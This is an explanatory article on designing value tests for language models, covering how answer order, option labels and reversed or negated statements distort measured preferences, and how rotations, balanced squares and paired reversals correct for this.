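# Balancing answer order, labels and statement direction in value tests for language models

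## Value tests, and how the form of a question can decide the answer

A value test for a language model is a set of questions whose answers serve as evidence of what the model favours, such as liberty over protection or honesty over kindness. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers usually test its values as a pollster would, by giving it statements or choices and counting the answers. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, collects such findings, including that models of the GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Llama families lean towards universalism and benevolence and away from power and achievement. The review uses "values" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses and makes no claim about inner experience.

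A systematic pattern in the answers can also come from the form of the questions. Even when the content stays the same, the answers can change with the order of the options, the letters in front of them, and whether "agree" means holding a value or rejecting it.

### Two questions and their parts

Take a statement to agree or disagree with:

> The law should let adults take serious risks with their own money.

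And take a choice between two courses of action:

> A user wants help putting his life savings into a friend's new restaurant. What should an assistant do?
> A. Help him carry out the plan.
> B. Try to talk him out of it.

Both are meant to measure the same value, autonomy, which here means leaving people to make their own decisions. Each is an *item*, which is one question or statement in a test, whatever its form. The *options* are the answers to choose from, and a *label* is the letter, number or symbol attached to an option. In "A. Help him carry out the plan", the label is "A" and the rest is the option's content.

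The statement about money is *forward-keyed*, because agreeing with it indicates more of the value. Its *reverse-keyed* counterpart is "The law should stop adults from taking serious risks with their own money", and agreeing with that indicates less of the value. A *variant* is one version of an item, with a given answer order, set of labels and direction of wording. The restaurant item has four variants if either course can come first and either can carry the letter A. The statement also has four, because it can be worded in two directions and "agree" and "disagree" can appear in either order.

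Keying applies to choices as well. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives the example of lottery problems in which the risky gamble is sometimes labeled A and sometimes B. This distinguishes respondents who like risk, who will switch letters to follow the gamble, from those who favor the letter B. Favoring a letter is a *response style*, a systematic tendency to answer based on a question's form rather than its content. The best-known response style is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

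### Reading the answer

Researchers have two main ways of turning a model's reaction into data, and the choice affects how much the form of the question matters.

Researchers can let the model write an answer and read the text. A model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt may produce "agree" on one run and "disagree" on the next. Running the prompt 50 times shows how often the model gives each answer, for example "agree" in 40 of the 50 runs. With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, which makes the output repeatable but hides how close the probabilities of the answers were.

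The text still has to be interpreted, either by a fixed rule that looks at the opening word or by a second model that reads the whole reply. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) applied both methods to the same replies from eight models judging short moral stories. The two methods gave different results for an average of 3.3% of replies to a plain question ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and 31.3% of replies to a negative one ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). The gap arises because "yes" to the negative question can mean either that the act was wrong or that it wasn't.

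A researcher can also get an answer without having the model write one. Before it emits its first token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the researcher can look up the ones that stand for answers. For a yes/no question, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes collecting the different spellings of each answer, discarding every other token, and treating what remains as the distribution of answers. Suppose that for the statement about money, the model assigns 0.48 to "Agree", 0.12 to "Disagree" and 0.40 to other openings, mostly "As", the start of "As an AI model I cannot...". Rescaling the two answers to sum to 1 raises "Agree" to 0.80 and leaves out the 0.40, mostly likely refusals, unless the researcher reports it separately.

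Token probabilities may approximate the frequencies that many identical queries would produce, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes, so one query can replace many. But not every provider discloses these probabilities, and some disclose them only for the few most probable tokens.

The first token of a reply can also mislead. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two failures. In *misalignment*, the model begins with something other than a label, such as "I believe the answer is A". In *misinterpretation*, it begins with a token that looks like a label but isn't used as one. For example, a reply to the restaurant item that opens "A good assistant would warn him" starts with "A" but favours option B. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises research finding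 that the option with the highest first-token probability frequently differs from the answer the model goes on to write, and that the written answers change less when the options are reordered.

The advantage of written answers over first-token probabilities depends on the model. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models simulate human respondents to political surveys, and repeated the questions with the options reversed and with letters in place of full text. They measured agreement between these versions with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with plain first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to write one valid option in a fixed format, and 0.76 when it answered freely and then classified its own answer. For models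 of 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method got above 0.34. The models were simulating people, so these figures may not carry over to a model answering for itself. Still, written answers look like the safer default for any model that follows instructions reliably, though even with a kappa of 0.76, many answers changed with the form of the question.

### One model, two opposite findings

Two research teams might test a model that has a strong habit of agreeing. One team shows it the statement about money 100 times. The other happens to use the reversed statement, and shows it that 100 times.

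| Statement shown | "Agree" in 100 runs | Finding, if this is the only question |
|---|---|---|
| The law should let adults take serious risks with their own money. | 95 | The model strongly favours autonomy |
| The law should stop adults from taking serious risks with their own money. | 95 | The model strongly favours protection |

Each finding looks solid by itself. With 95 answers out of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%, and a thousand more runs would only narrow it. Repetition reduces the random variation between runs but not the habit of agreeing, which is present in every run and which each team counts as an opinion. Someone has to compare the two results to see that the share of answers favouring autonomy is 95% on one wording and 5% on the other, an average of 50%.

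The restaurant item can fail in the same way. A model that always picks the option labelled A will look respectful of the user's plans in one variant and protective in the other.

Real models come close to this. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten recent models about twenty moral dilemmas, sometimes asking whether they approved of a course of action and sometimes whether they opposed it. The models too often answered "yes" to both or "no" to both. The largest effect, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, was −0.91 on a scale where either extreme means that the question's form decides every answer, though Huang notes that this estimate rests on incomplete data. The negative sign indicates a pull towards "no", so the model tends to reject both a statement and its opposite, the reverse of the pattern in the table.

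Rephrasing a question without reversing its direction doesn't reveal a model's preference for one answer word, because "yes" stays attached to the same side of the issue. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) estimates how cautious 16 models are about taking action. All 16 came out as cautious on the standard wording, and at least 15 did under each of five rephrasings that kept the question's direction, which a researcher would normally take for robustness. But when three other wordings reversed the direction, only seven models kept the same sign under all three, and four changed sign under every one.

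### From true-false examinations to questionnaires for models

Examiners met this problem long before language models existed. In the 1940s the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach studied true-false examinations, in which students who do not know an answer tend to mark "true". Samuel Messick explains in the encyclopedia article *Response Sets* that weak students therefore gain on the true items and lose on the false ones, so the false items separate strong students from weak ones better. In 1946 Cronbach named the general phenomenon *response set*, a habit or temporary disposition that makes people answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. Later psychologists reserved "response style" for the more lasting tendencies that appear across different tests.

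The classic remedy is the balanced scale, or balanced key, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* traces to Cronbach's 1946 paper and calls the standard probe. The researcher presents both a statement and its opposite, then checks whether respondents answer according to the content or favor one answer word. In people, the tendency to agree regardless of content is moderate. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick. With a gap of that size, 52% of people might agree with a statement while only 42% disagree with its opposite.

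Researchers mostly test models with questionnaires written for people. Ye and colleagues describe the common practice as keeping the original items and reformatting them as prompts. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does this with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which each description of a person is followed by the question "How much like you is this person?" The prompt offers six answers, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", and comes in two variants with the answers in opposite orders. This balances the order of the answers but leaves the direction of the descriptions as it was in the original questionnaire.

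Meyer and colleagues point out that many of the borrowed instruments contain few or no reverse-keyed items, a problem that matters far more for models than for people. They gave a 300-item personality inventory with nearly balanced keying to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five of the models returned the same number for every item. These percentages come from a personality test and describe differences between models rather than the size of the bias in any single model. The ten proprietary models in the study were less biased than the open ones. Still, this evidence suggests that a ranking of models based on items keyed in one direction would mostly reflect their response styles.

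Researchers also cannot assume that models are biased in the same direction as people. Braun expected five models to show acquiescence, a tendency to agree, but found that in English they leaned towards the word "no", whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. Huang and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, and found the same bias in every combination of eight models and six languages they tried. On average, models were about 22 percentage points less likely to endorse a given judgment of a story when the question named that judgment than when it named the opposite one. On the rating scales Meyer and colleagues used, some models were biased towards higher ratings and others towards lower ones.

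### Building the control in, or correcting afterwards

Messick lists three ways to deal with response sets: change the form of the test, change the directions given to the respondent, or correct the scores afterwards. A researcher has to settle the form and the directions before collecting data, for example by reversing half the statements or presenting the options in both orders. Huang contrasts his own crossed design with a family of corrections that estimate how strongly a model prefers an answer token when the prompt has no content, and then adjust the real answers by that amount.

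Such an adjustment assumes that the pull is the same on an empty question as on a real one. In a knowledge test, researchers can check this assumption against the answer key, because accuracy should rise if the correction works. The key can also reveal the bias itself, as it did when Braun tested models on legal texts with known answers. When he changed a neutral choice into a yes/no question in English, one model, Gemma 2 27B, gave 117% more correct "no" answers and 330% more incorrect ones, so he could see that many of the extra "no" answers were mistakes.

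Nobody can do this for the statement about money, because it has no correct answer. If a change of format produces more "disagree" answers, the extra ones might be bias, or the earlier format might have hidden a real leaning towards protection. The nearest substitute for an answer key is agreement between different methods. Huang let models state their decisions in free text, had a second model transcribe them, and found a median correlation of 0.87 with the same models' graded ratings. That is good evidence of a stable stance, but weaker than a match with a correct answer would be, because two methods can share a fault.

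A correction also cannot supply information that the test never collected. Suppose a questionnaire contains only forward-keyed statements, answered from 1 to 5, and a model averages 4. The extra point above the midpoint could come from the value being measured, from a habit of agreeing, or from both, and the data fit each explanation equally well. Adding reverse-keyed statements makes it possible to separate the two with simple arithmetic, because the value lowers the answers to those statements while the habit of agreeing raises them.

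The controls require additional calls, and reversing a statement also creates a new sentence with its own ambiguities. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* treats its reversed wordings as the noisier conditions. It uses the standard wording for its main figures and the reversals to identify models whose apparent caution is a preference for one answer. Changing the order of the options carries less of this risk because the wording stays the same.

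## Choosing the answer orders to run

The restaurant item has two courses of action, so it has only two answer orders. A researcher can run both and average the results, so that each course comes first half the time. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies with a model as the judge, does this with pairs of statements. In one study, the model favoured whichever statement came second by 0.036 on a probability scale. In another, order made almost no difference (0.003). Each of the earlier results used for comparison came from a single order, so an uneven split in them could reflect position or a real difference between the statements.

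The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of options. Three options have 6 orders, four have 24 and five have 120. In general, K options have K! = K × (K − 1) × ... × 1 orders. Few researchers can pay to run all of them, so most have to choose a smaller set.

### How much order can matter

Most methods for choosing answer orders come from work on exam questions, which have correct answers, so the harm from a bad order can be measured as lost accuracy. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, used the correct answers to find the best and worst order for each question. Between these two extremes, GPT-4's accuracy varied by 13 points on a logic test and by 53 points on abstract algebra. Accuracy on an ordinary test would fall somewhere in between.

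In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models by moving every correct answer to the same position. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always option A and 41.2% when it was always option D. They also described the standard remedy, averaging a model's answers over several orders, and compared versions of it that require less and more computation.

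Newer models do better on this kind of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated it with models of very different sizes. After five example questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed by 56.9 points depending on the position of the correct answer, while GPT-5.2's changed by 2.2. Position barely affected models that write out long reasoning before answering. However, GPT-5.2's accuracy still varied by 20.8 points in Chinese, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

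Using only one answer order in a value test of a large model would be risky. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top two or three options. The options in a good value item are all defensible, so this uncertainty should be common.

### Rotations, reversed rotations and neighbours

The smallest balanced set of orders comes from *cyclic rotation*. The researcher moves the first option to the end of the list and repeats this until the original order returns. For K options, this takes K runs, compared with K! for every possible order. In the table, A to D stand for the content of four options, regardless of their labels in the prompt.

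| Set | Orders | Each option in each position equally often? | Each option before and after each other option equally often? | Each option directly followed by each other option equally often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the four rotations | ABCD, CDAB | No | No | No |
| All four rotations | ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC | Yes | No | No |
| Rotations plus rotations of the reversed list | The four above, and DCBA, CBAD, BADC, ADCB | Yes | Yes | No |
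| Neighbour-balanced square | ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All orders | All 24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four rotations are not enough to balance answer order. In ABCD and CDAB, only A and C come first, so a preference for the first position helps only those two answers.

All four rotations fix this, but they mostly keep the same options next to each other. This could matter because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that position had the most influence when a model's top two options were at opposite ends of the list, and the least when they were side by side. If the top two are A and B, B directly follows A in three of the rotations and they are at opposite ends in the fourth. If they are A and C, exactly one option always separates them.

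Adding the rotations of the reversed list makes A come before B exactly as often as after it, and provides a check on the first four orders. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested two small Qwen3 models on 1,200 knowledge questions and compared each model's average over the four rotations with its average over the four reversed rotations. The two averages gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Single orders disagreed with each other on 42% and 28%, so rotation removed roughly half of the disagreement. The rest may come from the sequence of the options, or from pulls that averaging does not fully cancel.

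The neighbour-balanced square needs only four runs. Like the set of rotations, it is a *Latin square*, a grid in which every option appears once in each row and once in each column. Unlike the rotations, it also includes each of the twelve ways for one option to come directly before another exactly once. The first order is ABDC. Advancing every letter by one, so that A becomes B, B becomes C, C becomes D and D becomes A, gives BCAD. Repeating this step twice gives CDBA and DACB.

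For three options, no set of three orders has this property, so a researcher who wants it must run all six. For five options, ten orders are enough. Five come from ABECD and five from its mirror image, DCEBA, by repeatedly replacing each letter with the next one and E with A.

Balancing neighbours probably helps only modestly. Zheng and colleagues tried other sets of orders in which every option took every position once, and got results similar to those from the usual rotations. But with four options the square needs no more orders than the rotations, so there is little reason not to use it.

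### Labels that move with positions

In all of these designs, the labels usually run from A to D down the page, so the first option is also labelled A. A model that favours the first option might therefore favour its position or its letter. Averaging over a balanced set of orders cancels their combined effect but cannot separate the two.

Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of the letters from the effect of position in GPT-3.5 Turbo by shuffling the labels in one test and removing them in another. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the model's success rates when the correct answer was under each of the four letters. On a broad knowledge test, this was 5.5 points in the usual format, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels, so most of that model's bias came from the letters. Other models, including llama-30B, still favoured certain positions without labels.

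Shuffling the labels also made the questions harder, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. For a value test with written answers, it seems better to leave out the letters, ask the model to write the option it chooses, and still vary the order. A researcher who reads first-token probabilities needs the letters, but can keep them in alphabetical order while reordering the options. Varying the labels independently is worthwhile only for finding out whether the model favors certain letters or certain positions.

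### Mapping answers back and averaging them

When the order of the answers changes between runs, a count of how often a model chose "A" is of little use. The researcher has to record the order shown in every run and convert each letter back to the answer it stood for.

Suppose the restaurant item has four options: help him carry out the plan, warn him and then help, refer him to a financial adviser, or dissuade him. Suppose also that the model's preferences for these options are in the ratio 2:3:1:2, so without any bias it would choose them with probabilities 0.25, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.25. Position bias then multiplies the weight of whichever option is listed first by 6 and whichever is listed second by 2.

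In the first order, the weights become 12, 6, 1 and 2. They add up to 21, so the probability of "help" is 12/21, or 0.57. In the second order, "warn" comes first and is labelled A, so the model's probability for A is its probability for "warn". The table shows the rounded probabilities after converting letters to answers.

| Order shown | Help | Warn | Refer | Dissuade | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
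| Help, warn, refer, dissuade | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Help |
| Warn, refer, dissuade, help | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Warn |
| Refer, dissuade, help, warn | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 | Refer |
| Dissuade, help, warn, refer | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Dissuade |
| **Mean probability** | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 | Warn |
| **Mean log-probability, rescaled** | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 | Warn |

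Testing any single order would have mismeasured how strongly the model prefers its top answer, and three of the four would also have given the wrong top answer. Averaging only the first and third orders would give the wrong top answer too, with "help" at 0.35 and "warn" second at 0.24, because "help" was listed first in one of those orders and "warn" in neither.

There are three common ways to combine the four rows.

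A **majority vote** counts the top answer from each order. Here it produces a four-way tie, because the model chose the first option every time. Khan and colleagues break ties by mean probability, which would give "warn". The vote also discards the strength of each preference, so it suits tests with only one written answer per order.

The **mean probability** adds up each column and divides by the number of orders:

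P(option) = [P₁(option) + P₂(option) + ... + P_K(option)] / K

P₁(option) is the probability the model gave to the label attached to that option in the first order, and so on. The average is the chance of getting that answer if someone picks one of the orders at random. But it understates strong preferences. In the example, "warn" gets 0.35 instead of 0.375. Zheng and colleagues also found that averaging made the distribution of answers noticeably flatter.

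The **mean log-probability** averages the logarithms of each option's probabilities, converts the averages back, and rescales them to add up to 1. In the example, it recovers the model's preferences exactly. Taking logarithms turns the position pull from a multiplier into an amount added to each option's score. Each of the four options appears in every position once, so the same total is added to all of them, and rescaling removes it.

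This exact recovery depends on the assumptions in Zheng and colleagues' model. A language model's preference for an answer's content must not change with the order of the answers, and its bias toward a label or position must not depend on which content is assigned to it. Real language models may not fully satisfy either condition.

The choice between the three rules seems to make little difference to the winning answer. When Khan and colleagues compared them on knowledge questions, using coarsely compressed versions of their two models, accuracy under the mean log-probability and the vote differed by at most half a point, within the margin of error. However, the mean log-probability gave the closest agreement between the rotations and the reversed rotations in all eight settings where the models still performed above chance.

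For a value test, the mean probability is a sensible main figure because it also works with written answers. A researcher can run each order many times and use the share of runs that gave each answer, as Zheng and colleagues did with 100 sampled answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Taking logarithms of these shares fails if the model never chose an option, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Random orders and the nuclear benchmark

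A researcher can also draw orders at random. The weakest way to do this is to draw one order per item and use it every time. Positions even out over hundreds of items, but each item's score still depends on the order drawn for it.

Drawing a new order for every run is better, though a small number of runs can still be unbalanced. With five options and five runs, there is about a one in three chance that a given option never comes first. Five rotations take the same number of runs and put each option first exactly once. However, random orders vary which options appear next to each other, and they work with any number of runs. A test can combine the two approaches by randomly assigning each item's options to the letters A, B, C and D in a balanced square.

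*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) randomised the order of the answers on every run. Its 151 scenarios ask what a state should do in situations such as a nuclear crisis or an arms control negotiation, and they have no correct answers. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the states involved and adding sentences to some scenarios. Eight models answered each prompt five times. The researchers recorded every order and used it to identify which answer the model had chosen. They separately counted how often each model chose each position in the list.

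Since the orders were random, an uneven count is good evidence that position or label influenced the answers. In the crisis scenarios, which have five options, each position received 16.5% to 22.7% of a model's answers, compared with the 20% expected if neither had an effect. The arms control scenarios have only two options, cooperate or not, and some counts were much less even. Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65.3% of the time, GPT-5.2 61.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 54.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.9%.

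With two options, the gap between the two positions is the average amount an option gains by moving from first to second. The gain is about 31 percentage points for Llama (65.3 minus 34.7) and about 24 for GPT-5.2. Order effects in people tend to be smaller. Across 21 surveys, Pew Research Center (2019) found an average effect of 3 points on questions where people tick all the answers that apply, although one case reached 15. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

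Jensen and colleagues conclude that the position shares are not a major concern. That seems fair for the crisis scenarios, but a 31-point effect would badly distort a test that used only one order. Their randomisation prevents the effect from favouring either answer overall, but the effect still pulls the results towards an even split.

An even split between first and second options is weak evidence that a model ignores position. GLM-4.7 chose the first option in 49% of its arms control answers. A model that always answered by content would produce this split, but so would one that answered entirely by position, picking the first option on 49% of prompts and the second on the rest.

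In the scenarios about whether to acquire nuclear weapons, nearly every answer was against acquiring them, and the counts of chosen positions were almost perfectly even for every model. When a model nearly always gives the same answer, these counts mostly reflect where the random draw placed that answer. The models may still have been pulled toward one position, but too weakly to overcome such a strong preference.

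The benchmark also can't show how much of the variation between runs comes from answer order. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, but both the order and the random draw of tokens changed from run to run. Repeating some prompts in a fixed order would have separated the two effects.

### Rating scales can be reversed but not shuffled

Rotation works for the restaurant item because its options have no natural order, whereas the options on a rating scale do. In "agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree, disagree strongly", the order helps to show that "neutral" is the midpoint and that each step is a change of degree. A single rotation disrupts this order by placing "disagree strongly" directly before "agree strongly". If the answers then change, the cause could be either the model's bias toward certain positions or a more confusing question.

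Only the original order and its reverse keep a rating scale in sequence. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* uses both in its two-variant questionnaires. If a model favours the first position, the original order adds to one end of the scale and the reversed order adds equally to the other, so the average rating moves towards the middle instead of to one side. But reversal cannot balance the middle position. On a five-point scale, "neutral" is third in both orders, so a model that favours that position will seem to have moderate opinions.

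Studies differ in how much reversing the answer order changed their results. *Stance Drift* (2026), which studies how AI systems alter the messages they help people write, obtained a summary statistic of 0.570 with the usual order and 0.584 with the reverse. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that answers to survey questions varied greatly between ascending and descending scales. A summary statistic can stay stable while individual answers change in ways that cancel out, so a researcher should compare the two orders item by item.

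*Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of scale presentation. It presented each of 1,235 opinion survey questions from the OpinionQA collection with five reworded scales and six answer orders. It tested eight open-weight models, both as base models, trained only to continue text, and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

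The base models were highly unstable. They favoured early options, their answers varied with the labels, and they sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variation in responses by about half. Removing the labels made the instruction-tuned models more consistent when the options were in random order, which supports leaving labels out when a model can write its answer.

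Some of this instability may come from the shuffling itself. Only two orders keep a scale's sequence, so at least four of the six orders must have broken it. This makes for a demanding test of consistency, but the results probably overstate the error in a survey that only reverses its scales.

Pew Research Center's *Assessing different survey measurement approaches for news consumption* (2020) compared response orders in surveys of people and found differences that were consistent but not statistically significant. Survey researchers can give each person one randomly chosen direction and let the effects average out across the sample. A researcher testing a single model can give it both directions.

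Neither direction changes what agreement means, so a model that agrees with everything will get the same misleading score from both.

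## Writing the reversed version of each statement

To detect a model that agrees with everything, a test needs a second statement, for which agreeing counts against the value. There are two ways to write one. A *negated item* adds "not" or a similar word to the original. A *polar-opposite item* asserts the contrary without a negation word, as when "let" becomes "stop" in the statement about money. Either kind of reversal can be faulty, and the fault is easy to miss because the two statements still look like a pair.

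### From a value to a pair of statements

The first step is to write down what more and less of the value would look like. More autonomy means that adults make their own decisions even when they may end up worse off, and less means that others may overrule them for their own protection. Without this definition, "The law should help people save" might pass for the reverse of "People should be free to gamble", although someone can agree with both.

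The forward statement should make a single claim, without negation or words like "always". The strict denial of "always" is "not always", but its opposite is "never", which is a much stronger claim. "The law should let adults take serious risks with their own money" meets these requirements.

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to reverse statements. Its dataset, ProbVAA, contains 239 policy statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries compare parties. Native speakers wrote a negated version of each statement by adding the equivalent of "not" or "don't". To write an opposite version, they first tried changing the main verb, then the key adjective. If neither worked, they made the smallest change that inverted the meaning. With this method, the opposite version of the statement about money replaces "let" with "stop".

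To check whether the reversed statement is a true opposite, it helps to ask whether a sensible person could agree with both statements and whether one could reject both. The table shows the answers for six candidate reversals of the statement about money.

| Candidate reversal | Agree with both? | Reject both? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is not the case that the law should let adults take serious risks with their own money. | No | No | Strict negation, but clumsy |
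| The law should not let adults take serious risks with their own money. | No | Yes, if either policy seems acceptable | Usable negated item |
| The law should stop adults from taking serious risks with their own money. | No | Yes, for the same reason | Usable polar-opposite item |
| The law should stop people from taking serious risks with money. | Yes, because it also covers children and people who gamble with other people's savings | Yes | Fails: wider scope |
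| The law should discourage adults from taking serious risks with their own money. | Yes, by allowing the risks but taxing them | Yes | Fails: too weak |
| The law should stop adults from taking any risks with their own money. | No | Yes, by banning serious risks and allowing small ones | Fails: too strong |

No one should be able to agree coherently with both a statement and its reversed version, which rules out the fourth and fifth candidates. The sixth passes that test but still fails, because a person who wants to ban serious risks would reject both statements and look neutral despite holding a clearly protective view.

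The second candidate shows that adding "not" does not guarantee a strict negation. In everyday English, "should not let" means "should ban", which is a stronger claim than denying that the law has to permit something. Someone who thinks legislators could reasonably decide either way can therefore reject both that sentence and the original.

People should then judge the pairs, ideally several who did not write them. Software can help find suspicious items but is unreliable for the final decision. When Huang, Lu and Cai prepared their moral stories in six languages, an automatic screen flagged 184 machine translations, but the researchers set aside only 71 after reading them. Relying only on a language model is also risky because a model that mishandles "not" in the test may mishandle it in the check too.

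The last step is a pilot, first with a few people who answer both versions some time apart, and then with several models. If the models' answers flip as expected on nine of ten autonomy pairs, but most models agree with both statements in the tenth, the problem is most likely the tenth pair's wording.

### What it means to reject both

A strict negation and a polar opposite differ in what they reveal about a respondent in the middle.

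| Answers to the original and the reversal | With a strict negation | With a polar opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, disagree | Favours autonomy | Favours autonomy |
| Disagree, agree | Does not favour autonomy, but may be neutral | Favours protection |
| Agree, agree | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Disagree, disagree | Contradiction | Middle position, or a habit of rejecting |

Suppose a respondent thinks a country may reasonably either allow or ban serious financial risks. They reject "The law should let adults take serious risks with their own money" and also reject the version with "stop". Half of their answers favour autonomy, a fair score for a middle position. With the strict negation, they reject the original and agree that "it is not the case that the law should let adults" take the risks. Both answers count against autonomy, so they score zero and look as protective as someone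 who wants a ban.

Polar opposites are better for measuring the value, but strict negations are better for detecting inconsistency, because rejecting both a statement and its strict negation is usually incoherent. A respondent might still reject both to object to the question, for instance because a word like "serious" is too vague.

A researcher who uses polar opposites should treat agreement with both statements differently from rejection of both. Agreeing with both is good evidence of a response style or a misreading, but rejecting both may be neither. Counting it as a pull towards "no" would then overstate the model's bias, even where the value score is right. The simplest remedy is to offer a middle answer, such as "neither agree nor disagree". A researcher who needs a yes or no can add strict negations for a few items, or ask the model to explain its position in a sentence.

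Discarding every item with inconsistent answers is not a good solution, because the remaining items can make a model look more opinionated than it is. Ceron and colleagues analysed a model's politics using only the statements that passed all their tests, including both reversals, and they forced a choice between two answers. This removes many accidental answers, but it also removes statements on which the model coherently holds a middle position.

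Middle positions are probably not the main reason that current models say "no" to both sides. Huang acknowledges that forced yes/no answers cannot fully separate neutrality from inconsistency, since someone can neither approve nor oppose a course of action. But when he let models state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of 23,035 replies committed to one of the two courses of action. This makes widespread indifference unlikely, though it doesn't rule out middle positions, because a respondent who has to choose between two bad options may pick one without approving of it.

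### How models handle negation

ProbVAA was an early measure of how often models reverse their answers when a statement is reversed. Ceron and colleagues compared the answers to 50 original statements with the answers to a paraphrase, a negated version and an opposite version of each. They used Cohen's kappa, which, like Fleiss's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A good result is a high positive kappa for the paraphrases and a strongly negative one for the negated and opposite versions, since the answers to those should change.

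| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negated | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B handled paraphrases as consistently as the students but was much worse at reversals. Neither kind of reversal was clearly easier, since three models did slightly better with "not" and three with opposites.

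The size of the gap between the models and the students is uncertain because the lowest possible kappa depends on how often a respondent agrees. A respondent who always gives opposite answers to a statement and its reversed version scores −1 if they agree with half of the original statements, but only −0.47 if they agree with 80% of them. The models that mostly agreed may therefore have been more consistent than their kappas suggest. The share of pairs with contradictory answers would be easier to interpret.

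These models are now old, and later work has examined why negation causes trouble. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences. One sentence in each pair was positive, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a", and the other was negated, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model was correct if it gave the right continuation a higher score than the wrong one, so guessing would be correct half the time.

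Accuracy was 92% to 97% on the positive sentences and 45% to 58% on the negated ones. The models did respond to the word "not", since adding it shifted the odds towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of pairs, but the shift was often too small to change which answer they favoured. For example, a model might favour "frog" over "mammal" by 50 to 1 in the positive sentence and still favour it, wrongly, by 2 to 1 in the negated one.

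Zhou and colleagues traced many of these errors to the later layers of the models, which promoted words associated with the negated concept. When they stopped the attention components in those layers from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%.

In a value test, this kind of error would look like acquiescence. A model that favours letting adults take risks might agree with the original statement, give too little weight to the "not", and also agree with the negated version. The evidence is indirect, because completing a factual sentence is a different task from judging a statement. The strongest current models may also make fewer such errors.

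Negative questions pose a further problem even for newer models, because "yes" can mean either of two opposite things. Human languages differ in their usual convention, and some have a special word for contradicting a negative, such as German "doch" and French "si". Going by the full sentence of each reply, Huang and colleagues found that models vary too:

- In English, "yes" to "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?" affirmed the verb in the question only 22% of the time on average. For questions that began "Don't you think", the corresponding figure was 99%.
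- For questions with a negated adjective, like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", "yes" affirmed the adjective in 97% of replies in English and 21% in Chinese.
- For a Japanese question meaning "Do you not oppose?", Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B mostly used one convention, and Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral Medium 3.5 the other.

The underlying judgments were much more stable. Across the stories, scores based on full sentences after a negative question had a median correlation of 0.94 with scores from freely written answers to other prompts, while scores based on the opening "yes" or "no" had a median correlation of 0.67 with scores from the sentences those words began.

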